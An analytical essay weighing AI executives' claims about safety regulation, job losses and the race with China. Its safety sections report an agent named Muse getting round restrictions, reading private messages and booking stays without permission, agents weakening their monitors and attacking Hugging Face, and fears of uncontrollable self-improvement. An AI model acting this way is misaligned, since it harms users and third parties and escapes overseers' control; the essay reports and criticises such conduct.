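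The extra months did not remove every fault either. According to BOL News, Meta staff reported in the week of the launch that Muse had got around its safety restrictions. A user had asked it to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it exposed the user's personal iCloud photos. Shah had said that nobody could guarantee Muse would never make a mistake.

### What customers can punish

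Customers can keep AI safe only if they notice that an agent is misbehaving, blame the company that sold it and switch to a safer agent. The company must then respond to the lost money by spending more on safety, and its rivals must do the same for fear of losing customers too. If any step fails or happens too late, the company has less reason to be careful.

Markets, engineers and existing law are sometimes enough. In a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, *Not a-Muse-d!*, one Meta employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Someone in that position can see the charge, knows which agent made it and can delete the app. Meta sells Muse subscriptions for $20 and $100 a month, so it has good reason to fix a fault that drives subscribers away. Zuckerberg is probably right about mistakes like this one, and a special law for AI would add little.

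Customers had not obviously punished Meta by November. Reuters counted more than 10 million downloads since the launch, and about a quarter of the people who had set up accounts were returning each day. These figures don't support Zuckerberg's claim, but they don't refute it either, because most users may never have run into a serious fault, and Meta had promoted the app heavily to its 3.6 billion existing users.

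The argument weakens when customers can't see the failure. Another Meta employee learned that Muse could read her messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, only because it reminded her to answer her sister. She didn't recall giving it access. If Muse had read the messages without mentioning them, she would have had no reason to complain or stop using it. Reuters described the incident to people at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, and together they got Muse to read Signal messages again. On an Android phone, Muse used its permission to see notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and tools meant for people with disabilities.

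Customers may be unable to understand a failure even when they can see it. Muse sent a third employee two bank balances, down to the cent, although he had never discussed banking with it. He feared they belonged to someone else. Meta said that many such messages were hallucinations, or things an AI model makes up, and that it had already dealt with them. Reuters couldn't establish whether Muse was leaking real balances or inventing them. An ordinary customer would have even less chance of telling a privacy breach from a harmless invention, and so wouldn't know how worried to be.

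Zuckerberg could reply that other companies sometimes catch what customers miss. Apple restricted the tools Muse had used on its laptops after a magazine columnist accused the agent of reading his private chats. Some banks and retailers have blocked AI agents altogether, and none of these companies needed a new law to act. This is good evidence that market pressure doesn't come only from individual customers, but Apple acted two months after the launch, following a public accusation.

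Customers have even less influence over what happens before a product goes on sale. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write the training code for its successor, and the model disables a check that keeps interrupting its work. Customers can't return a model they haven't bought. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed real cases of agents weakening the systems that monitored them, according to Reuters. Huang's advice covers part of this problem. In ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026), he says that a company should also pause if it senses that it is losing control of development. But the company has to notice first, and OpenAI's researchers didn't know about the July breach while it was happening.

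That breach is also the clearest case of an externality, a harm that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Hugging Face wasn't a customer for the agents that attacked it, so it couldn't respond by taking its business elsewhere. OpenAI's customers could have left over the breach, and some companies may hesitate to use agents with that record. But a customer with a difficult task might see an agent's skill at getting past obstacles as a reason to buy it.

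Zuckerberg's argument is about agents that do what their users ask, but users, including fraudsters, can ask for things that hurt others. Even an ordinary request can put people's interests in conflict. An agent that buys up concert tickets the second they go on sale serves its user at the expense of everyone typing by hand. Zuckerberg acknowledged such conflicts in his August essay, quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, where he wrote that no technological solution "can align with everyone's opposing interests and values at once". His answer was to spread the technology widely enough that no one has too much power. That might work for haggling over a price, where each side can have its own agent. It is less reassuring about a cyberattack or an engineered disease, where one attacker may do great damage even if most people's agents are trying to stop it.

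Lastly, some failures can't be undone. Muse runs on Meta's computers, so Meta can correct it for every user at once. Muse Glimmer runs on a laptop, and Meta released it as an open-weight model (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*), so anyone can download and keep the numbers that make up the trained model. If Meta found a dangerous flaw six months later, it could publish a better version, but it couldn't delete the copies people already had. Nothing suggests that Muse Glimmer has such a flaw. But with a much more capable model, one mistake could do serious harm, and customers who left afterwards would be punishing the company for something it could no longer fix.

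### What existing law can reach

Huang is right that existing law has something to offer, because courts can help some of the people whom markets leave out. Hugging Face couldn't punish OpenAI as a customer, but it could sue. To win a negligence case, it would generally have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused it a loss. It would have real advantages, since OpenAI has admitted that its agents carried out the attack, outside investigators have described what the agents did, and OpenAI has plenty of money to pay damages.

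The two kinds of law he named to CBS News fit the breach less well. American hacking law mainly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and OpenAI's staff neither intended the attack nor knew of it at the time. Product liability law can make even a careful manufacturer pay for harm that a defective product causes to buyers or bystanders. But it developed for goods that companies sell, and OpenAI was running these agents in an internal test. Courts have also disagreed about when software counts as a product.

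Companies can also try to pass responsibility on to others. Zuckerberg says liability gives AI developers a strong reason to prevent harm, but Meta has tried to reduce its own liability. Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does, according to Reuters. A court might refuse to enforce such a term, and a contract between Meta and a user can't normally take away someone else's right to sue Meta.

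It is also hard to prove that an AI model caused harm. If the two bank balances were real, the account holders probably don't know that Muse sent their balances to a Meta employee. To sue, they would have to find out and then show that Muse was the source, and most of the evidence is on Meta's computers. Tracing a disease outbreak to the model that helped someone design the germ would be even harder, especially if that person had used a downloaded copy that kept no records.

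Some harms would be too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion (1% of $500 billion). If it could remove the danger by spending $20 billion on safety, the world would be $80 billion better off on average, but the company would be $15 billion worse off. A company that cared only about its own money would therefore take the risk, even if it was certain that a court would find it liable. Compulsory insurance might improve its incentives, but would require a new law. If a model caused human extinction, nobody could sue, so liability would give the company no additional reason to prevent it.

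Lawsuits also come mostly after the harm. The prospect of one can make a company careful beforehand, but only if the company expects someone to discover the harm, prove who caused it and collect the money. It may not expect that for the largest or best-hidden harms.

Existing law can sometimes work sooner when a regulator enforces it. The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal* reports that the Irish Data Protection Commission got the social network X to stop training AI on information about third parties that its agent, Grok Bot, had collected, such as holiday photos that someone had sent to a friend who used the agent. The third parties had never chosen to use Grok Bot, and they didn't have to sue. The case supports Huang's view that older laws can work for new technology. But data protection law sets duties in advance and gives a regulator the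 power to enforce them, which is much of what his opponents want for AI safety in general.

### The risk of writing rules too early

Defenders of the present system can reply that a bad law may be harder to correct than a bad product. Lawmakers who wrote detailed rules for chatbots in 2023 would probably have focused on what chatbots say. Companies would then have spent their safety budgets on preventing offensive answers, while the trouble in 2026 came from agents that broke into computers. Companies may also do no safety testing beyond what the law requires. If the required test is the wrong one, the whole industry makes the same mistake, whereas companies that choose their own methods can learn from one another.

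Rules can also favour large companies. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, but all of it for a start-up that takes in $20 million. Huang went further and accused the AI leaders who call for action of wanting fewer obligations. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have," he said, according to Hong. He may have meant competition law, which rivals could break by agreeing to slow down together. A new safety law might also protect companies in court if they could use an official certificate as proof that they had taken reasonable care.

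These are good reasons to write rules carefully, but weaker reasons to have none. A law can exempt small companies, and it can rule out passing an official test as a defence against a lawsuit. It can also require a company to let independent experts examine its systems and to report serious incidents, without specifying which tests the experts must run. Such a law would go out of date more slowly than a list of forbidden behaviours. Waiting to learn more is sensible when a mistake is easy to correct, but much less so when it might be permanent.

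The two sides also agree on more than their slogans suggest. Zuckerberg calls independent evaluation "industry best practice", and Huang supports auditors. If every frontier developer already invites outside evaluators, a law requiring it would change little for responsible companies and would mainly affect a company that refused. Zuckerberg could answer that evaluators do better work when a company wants their advice than when a law forces it to listen. He may be right about companies that want advice, but his proposal doesn't address companies that refuse it.

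### Wang's warning about the default path

On 22 November 2026, two months after Zuckerberg's post, his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published a much more worried one. Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people's actions over the next year would have great consequences. He was reacting to news that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, with the help of the company's Claude model. Wang expected AI models to automate all of AI research, and he found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*).

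Wang believed a good future was possible but probably required "the whole industry taking meaningfully different actions from the 'default path'", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He also criticised the "lazy thinking" of people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe.

Wang disagrees with Zuckerberg about where the industry's default path leads. Zuckerberg argued in his post that customers and liability already push every developer towards safety, and that a developer who neglects alignment will fall behind. If those pressures were strong enough, the default path would be fairly safe. Wang thinks it leads somewhere people should refuse to go. He also thinks that progress on alignment is not enough by itself, because the field could move faster than people can understand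 or monitor even if each system did what its users asked.

Wang and Zuckerberg may hardly disagree about what to do next. Wang didn't call for a pause or a new law. Common Dreams quotes Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, who agreed with much of Wang's post but noticed that it never said Meta would slow down or that the government should step in. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out that Wang didn't say whether Meta's own approach was part of the default path. After the post drew heavy criticism, Wang defended Meta by citing the Muse delay, the voluntary accord that Meta and its rivals had signed with President Trump in September, and Zuckerberg's call for developers to use most of their computing power to serve customers. If Wang meant that other developers should behave more like Meta, he and Zuckerberg want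 the same things.

The computing pledge is the most relevant of these to Wang's fear, because it is about AI self-improvement. But Zuckerberg promised "the significant majority" of Meta's computing power and Wang spoke of "the vast majority", and neither gave a figure. Meta expected to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on data centres and other long-term investments in 2026, according to Lichtenberg. If a fifth of that went towards AI that improves itself, Meta could still keep its promise while spending at least $27 billion a year on what Wang warned about.

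## The claim that fears for jobs are exaggerated

Claims about jobs are easier to check than claims about extinction, because payroll companies and governments count jobs every month. Company leaders have also made job forecasts that include numbers and dates.

### Amodei's forecast and Huang's replies

On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported Amodei's view that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment up to 10–20% within one to five years (May 2026 to May 2030). The quoted wording is the reporters' summary of an interview. In a direct quotation, Amodei also described a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". He said AI producers had a duty to be honest about this.

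The two parts of Amodei's forecast don't have to come true together. Suppose an eighth of American jobs are entry-level white-collar ones. Losing half of those would put about 6% of workers out of a job. If none of them found other work, unemployment would rise from about 4% to about 10%, the bottom of his range. Reaching 20% would take heavy job losses among experienced or manual workers as well. But if most of the people who lost entry-level jobs soon found others, unemployment might hardly change.

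In 2025, Huang replied that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, but he didn't say what was wrong with the forecast. He was more specific around the start of May 2026, in an interview with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he called it "ridiculous" to scare people into believing that AI would eliminate 50% of entry-level jobs. He said such predictions came from chief executives like himself who "adopt a God complex" and come to think they know everything. He estimated that AI had created more than half a million jobs in the last few years, because companies that use it grow faster and hire more people.

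Huang also argued that people who predict mass job losses confuse a job's task with its purpose. A software engineer's task is to write code, but the purpose is to solve problems and spot new needs, so the engineer still has plenty to do when a machine writes the code.

The forecast that Huang called "complete nonsense" in July was that AI would "destroy half of the American jobs", as he put it to Axios. Amodei had not predicted that. It is more than twice as bad as Amodei's worst figure, 20% unemployment. In an American workforce of about 170 million people, 20% unemployment would mean about 34 million out of work, while half of all jobs is more than 80 million. Huang's May remark is much closer to what Amodei said, although Huang left out the words "white-collar".

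### The softening in spring 2026

Altman publicly changed his mind that spring, telling a conference in Sydney that AI would not bring the "jobs apocalypse" some AI companies talk about, according to CTV News. He had expected "more impact on entry-level white-collar jobs being eliminated by now", and he admitted that "my intuitions were just off". His error about the years up to 2026 is little evidence about 2030, although someone who has misjudged the first few years has reason to be less sure about the next few.

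The day before, Huang had told Channel News Asia that many chief executives' story connecting AI to job losses was "just too lazy". He asked how companies could have laid people off because of AI two years ago if AI had become "productive and useful only six months ago". That is a good question for executives who blame AI for layoffs, but its premise is hard to reconcile with his own estimate of half a million new jobs. If AI became useful only in late 2025, it can't have been helping its users grow and hire for several years. Some of the new jobs may have been in building data centres and AI products, but Huang didn't give that as the reason.

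Amodei also softened his warnings about jobs, but only briefly. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces his statements over the year. In a January essay, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job", which then expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. By June, he was saying that significant, lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and he wanted governments to consider wage insurance and a universal basic income.

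In May, Amodei was talking about 90% of the work within a job, but CTV News summarised his argument as being about 90% of jobs. Automating 90% of jobs would leave most people without work, whereas everyone might stay employed if 90% of the work in each job were automated. CTV News also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably soon sell shares to the public, which gave both men a reason to sound reassuring.

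### When higher productivity keeps people in work

Amodei's May argument is a version of the Jevons paradox, in which using something more efficiently leads people to use more of it. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, gives the example of coal. As steam engines came to need less coal for the same work, steam power became cheap enough to use in many more places, and Britain burned more coal. Slok expects the same for legal, consulting and financial services.

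Whether this protects jobs depends on how much more people buy. Suppose 100 accountants prepare tax returns, and AI takes over 90% of the work on each return. Ten accountants could then do the work of the original 100, so all 100 would keep their jobs only if customers wanted ten times as many returns.

| Growth in demand | Accountants needed if AI does 90% of the work | Accountants needed if AI does 95% of the work |
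|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 20 | 10 |
| 5 times | 50 | 25 |
| 10 times | 100 | 50 |
| 20 times | 200 | 100 |

Most people need only one tax return a year, however cheap it gets, so accountants who do nothing else would lose work. Demand for software could grow much more. Huang complained to the Special Competitive Studies Project that the pessimists treat demand for code as if it were fixed at a billion lines a day, when "we need a trillion lines of code written". A thousandfold increase would easily keep programmers busy even if each became ten times as productive. But people may not pay for all the code they need, and Huang gave no price at which anyone would buy a trillion lines.

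The price determines how much more customers have to spend to keep all 100 accountants employed. If a return used to cost $1,000 and now costs $100, customers who buy ten times as many returns spend the same as before. But if AI companies and accounting firms keep part of the saving and the price falls only to $500, customers have to spend five times as much to buy ten times as many returns.

The argument also assumes that AI never does more than 90% of the work. At 95%, each accountant is twice as productive as at 90%, so demand has to double to keep everyone in work. At 100%, there is no work left for accountants, however much demand grows. Amodei expects AI to keep improving quickly, so his reassurance in May might describe a temporary stage, which would be consistent with his warning in June.

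Even if demand eventually rises enough to preserve jobs, it can rise too slowly to prevent losses in the meantime. If productivity rises tenfold in two years but demand takes ten years to grow as much at a steady rate, only about 16 of the 100 accountants would have work at the end of the second year. Lichtenberg makes a similar point against Amodei, who has often said that AI is moving faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. Faster progress gives customers less time to find new uses for the cheaper work.

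Finally, the claim that "everyone does the 10%" assumes that everyone is able to do the work that remains. If that work is checking the AI's output and dealing with difficult clients, a firm may want people with 15 years' experience to do it. Overall employment could then stay steady while young people struggled to start their careers.

### What has happened to young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found this kind of pattern in American payroll records. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed group of firms that use the payroll company ADP, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could take over or speed up their tasks.

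Overall, they found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment at these firms rose about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose about 4%.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

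Firms were hiring fewer newcomers, but the young workers who already had these jobs weren't losing them at a faster rate. The declines came mainly in occupations where AI tends to do the task for the user, judging by Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use AI more as a helper.

None of this proves that AI caused the gap, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. Young workers' employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. To test other explanations, they adjusted for how easily people can do each job from home, which reduced the difference to 15.2 points. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees reduced it to 9.1 points. Adjusting for both factors and for interest rates left a difference of 8.0 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

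The effect of education is difficult to interpret. Something unrelated to AI may have hurt graduate jobs, but language models are also especially good at the formal, written knowledge that universities teach. A calculation that removes the effect of education may therefore also remove some of the effect of AI.

The sample also calls for caution because ADP's larger clients dominate it. The same economists note in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the gap is bigger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Government records show a similar pattern, though. *You’re (not) Hired*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed combinations of industry and state over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

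The Census paper describes the fall in hiring as immediate, which makes it harder to blame AI for all of it. According to Employ America, a research group, only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT came out. Some firms may have stopped hiring in anticipation of AI, but a tool that so few firms used is unlikely to have already replaced many workers.

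### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that many studies have mistaken the effect of remote work for that of AI. Junior employees need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, both of which are harder when people work from home, so firms that went remote may prefer experienced workers. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the jobs AI can help with. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom.

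The researchers examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they considered AI alone, they found that the junior share of new hires fell by about 5 percentage points in occupations much more exposed to it. They found almost the same figure for remote work alone. When they analysed both together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply, often to a level they couldn't distinguish from zero.

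Lambert and Schindler also checked what employers had actually done. Among employers with a similar mix of occupations, those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted more of their hiring towards experienced people. Lambert and Schindler had no equally broad record of which firms had adopted AI, so they couldn't run the same check for AI adoption. They don't claim to have ruled out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

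Other studies point to remote work. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI didn't explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. Temple University (2026) reports that its economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

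The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release, which would mean AI did not start the decline. But Lambert and Schindler date the sharp break in their figures to late 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared. That timing is also hard to attribute to AI, because hardly any firms were using it yet.

Remote work probably explains part of the decline in junior hiring, but it explains what has happened since less convincingly. The large shift to working from home came in 2020 and 2021, while the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured was still widening in mid-2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end. Controlling for remote work alone shrank that gap only slightly. Both teams could be right, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the number of young employees, while Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share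 of new hires.

Evidence on unemployment is more reassuring. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, which suggests a cause broader than AI. But a graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a café instead is not unemployed, so these findings are compatible with a loss of entry-level office jobs.

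Results from other countries are mixed too. Rost and Stephany summarise an International Monetary Fund study of 110 economies. It found that job advertisements for AI-exposed occupations fell relative to those for other occupations after ChatGPT's release, but the fall was not significantly larger for junior posts than for senior ones.

### The statements against the record

The early end of Amodei's range, one year, has passed, and American unemployment stood at 4.2% in June 2026, far below 10%. The range runs until May 2030, and unemployment would have to rise by about six points by then to reach 10%. It has risen that fast before, climbing from about 5% to 10% in under two years in the recession that began at the end of 2007.

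Peter McCrory, Amodei's own head of economics, wrote in July that AI had caused no material increase in unemployment, and that he did not expect AI to make it "noticeably higher a year from now". Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found no relative worsening among workers in jobs with many tasks that people use Claude to automate. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI was already replacing experienced workers in large numbers. It is weaker evidence about graduates, because unemployment figures usually classify people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked in an office would not be counted as an unemployed office worker. McCrory acknowledged that hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI had softened.

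The data support Altman's admission that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level jobs than he expected. They also support part of Huang's complaint about layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that departures from exposed jobs had not increased, though they cite another study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California.

But Huang can't use the same data to show that the danger is imaginary. If AI became useful only in late 2025, as he says, figures up to June 2026 cover about the first half-year of its effects. His "complete nonsense" remark is a forecast about later years, which nobody has data on yet.

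Managers' plans give some indication of hiring over the next two years. Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. Among firms that needed entry-level staff and had neither sustained growth nor sustained decline in revenue, 28.5% expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring, 4.5% expected it to increase hiring and 67% expected no effect. Managers also expected to hire fewer experienced people, though the drop was smaller. These answers suggest that far more German firms expect AI to reduce entry-level hiring than to increase it, but they don't suggest that half of entry-level jobs are about to disappear.

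The same survey contained an experiment that partly supports Huang's distinction between task and purpose. Rost and Stephany randomly assigned managers to answer questions about either standardised entry-level work or entry-level work requiring judgement and independent problem-solving. Managers asked about the second kind were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring someone. A junior employee whose job is to solve problems seems safer than one whose job is to produce routine code, but many first jobs consist largely of routine work.

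### Whether warnings cause shortages

Huang told the Special Competitive Studies Project that it would be hurtful "if we convinced all the young college graduates to not be software engineers" and the country then needed more of them than ever. That harm would occur only if the warnings led students to choose other subjects and employers later wanted more engineers than they could find.

Demand for software engineers does seem to be rising, according to data Ma cites from the hiring site Indeed. But a shortage of beginners should also make firms compete for them, and the opposite has happened. In Lambert and Schindler's four countries, entry-level hires in 2023 to 2025 were between 14% and 29% below their earlier level, while senior hires were between 5% and 21% above it. Temple University cites figures from the job site ZipRecruiter showing that entry-level posts fell from 43.4% of American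 job advertisements in March 2023 to 38.6% in March 2026. Lambert and Schindler also describe a 2025 study by Azar and colleagues, which found that starting pay for junior posts fell by 6.3% at firms exposed to AI.

These figures show no general shortage of beginners by 2026. They can't show whether one is coming, because a student who gave up on computer science after reading Amodei's forecast in May 2025 would not have graduated until about 2029. University enrolment would show any such change sooner. But a fall in computing enrolment wouldn't by itself prove Huang right, because students also hear from older friends who can't find work. Researchers would need to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the weak job market, for instance by comparing students who had heard the forecast with similar students who hadn't.

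Warnings might do more damage by influencing employers. In May 2025, Axios described private conversations in which executives considered leaving posts unfilled until they knew whether AI could do the work. A manager who believes that junior staff will soon be unnecessary may stop hiring them before AI can replace them. Sales talk could discourage hiring just as Amodei's warning might. In January 2025, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as "a sort of mid-level engineer".

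A shortage of experienced engineers could then follow even if students ignored every warning. Firms will want today's junior staff as senior staff in ten years, and Rost and Stephany ask how firms will develop that expertise if AI does the work beginners used to learn from. If the shortage Huang warns of arrives, firms that stopped training beginners may have done more to cause it than students who were scared away.

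## The claim that slowing down would lose the race

Some leaders say the United States must keep developing AI quickly even if the dangers are real, because otherwise China will overtake it. Companies make the same argument about each other.

### Huang and Trump on winning

In November 2025 Huang told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". He pointed to China's cheaper energy and lighter regulation, and complained of cynicism in the West. Hours later he issued a softer statement, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that it was vital that America win by "racing ahead and winning developers worldwide". The forecasts differ, but both statements support lighter rules at home.

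The following July he warned that overreacting to fears about AI could slow its adoption and weaken America's competitive edge, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*. In his December 2026 statement to Congress, he called an American win "imperative for our national security, our economic prosperity" and the spread of democratic values. House members wanted to ask him about Chinese access to Nvidia's chips, so he had good reason to stress his patriotism. According to the Los Angeles Times, he had briefly resigned in November after reports of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and returned after Trump talked to Nvidia's board. He told the lawmakers that he didn't think he had given her sensitive information.

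Few members of Congress would disagree that America should win. Huang's statement counts against limits on AI only if limits would make America lose.

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower development, Trump told reporters in Ireland who asked about it that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He allowed that guardrails were possible but said "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Trump was combining a denial of the dangers with an argument about China, but he would not need the China argument to justify accepting the dangers if they won't happen.

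His view has probably mattered more than any executive's. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Republicans followed his lead and did little to limit AI by law. That could change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

### Amodei's use of the same argument

Leaders who warn about AI also worry about China. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" because, he argued, authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed.

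Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for a slowdown. He still thought that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", but he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had persuaded him that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

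Two people who agree about China can therefore disagree about whether to slow down. Suppose two advisers both think that slowing down would raise the chance of a Chinese lead from 10% to 20%, and that a Chinese lead would be half as bad as losing control of AI. For both of them, that increase is as bad as adding 5 percentage points to the risk of losing control. The first adviser thinks slowing down would cut that risk by 8 points, from 12% to 4%, so she wants to slow down. The second thinks it would cut the risk by only 1 point, from 2% to 1%, so he wants to go fast. A leader who talks only about China leaves out how much slowing down would reduce the risk of losing control.

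China is also only one of Amodei's reasons for calling a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gave two others, AI's great benefits and his belief that people can build it safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". His stated position implies that he would not let competition with China justify building something he thought was bound to go wrong.

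Amodei also applies the argument to rival companies. He thinks a careful developer can influence its competitors to adopt better practices, and has the most influence when it is ahead, though he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead causes others to race towards superintelligence too. Amodei concedes that a company can still set an example from second place, which Zvi reasonably takes as a point against racing for first.

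A speaker who argues from "America must win" to "America must not slow down" must also assume that everyone is racing toward the same goal, that a small lead would decide the race, that rules would slow the leader more than the follower, and that the follower would refuse limits of its own.

### Whether there is one race

Countries can compete to build superintelligence, to use AI in factories, to sell models and chips abroad, and to arm their soldiers. A country might lead in one of these and trail in another. China's national programmes aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, research, education and public services, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

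Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race with China is largely a Western narrative. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". In the United States, by contrast, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

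The critics are making a claim about the Chinese government's intentions, which can change and which outsiders can only partly observe. A government that wants better factories still pays for many of the data centres and researchers it would need for superintelligence. Chinese companies may also have ambitions beyond the official plan. So the evidence counts against the idea that the two governments are racing towards the same goal, but it doesn't show that China would stay out of such a race if winning became possible.

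American talk of a race could also help start one. After Amodei's September essay, the state-run Global Times called his plan a "Cold War playbook". It also quoted Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, who said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as a technology that settles national security and the future of civilisation (article summarised in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and a Chinese official who believes him has a reason to go faster, even if Beijing had other priorities before.

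### Whether a small lead decides it

Zuckerberg's August claim that a delay of even a month could seriously damage American leadership assumes that small leads matter a great deal. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a lead would involve, how large it would be and how long it would last. He accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a slightly better model would bring military domination, since a country's strength also depends on its factories, energy, engineers and allies. History gives his doubt some support, as the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and couldn't dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

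Leads in AI may also be too short to be worth much. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that trading lasting safety for a temporary advantage makes no sense. But a small gap in performance scores can still represent several months of work, and someone who fears China could see the shrinking gap as a reason to speed up.

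Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to care about a small lead. If AI systems took over most AI research, a country seven months ahead might make several years' progress before its rival reached the same point. Rendall and colleagues accept that superintelligence could arrive quickly enough to give one state a decisive advantage, though they also cite analysts who think countermeasures or spying would prevent this.

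But Wang's warning about self-improving AI applies to both countries. The first to build it might not be able to control it. Rendall and colleagues list this as one of three dangers of racing, along with the risks that America might lose and that the race might start a war. For example, a government that feared its rival's AI was about to locate its missile submarines might be quick to fire in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded. Nobody can measure how likely this is, but it means that a country could win the race and still not be safe, a possibility Huang's statement to Congress leaves out.

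### How much of the lead a slowdown would cost

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* quantifies the premise that rules would slow America more than China. According to the research group Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk adds two months because American developers often keep their best models private for a while. Amodei similarly thinks American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about his November essay.

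China would be further behind if it weren't learning from American progress. ChinaTalk compares China to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese developers can train their models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. They can also copy published techniques, buy training data after the price has dropped, or steal secrets. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months.

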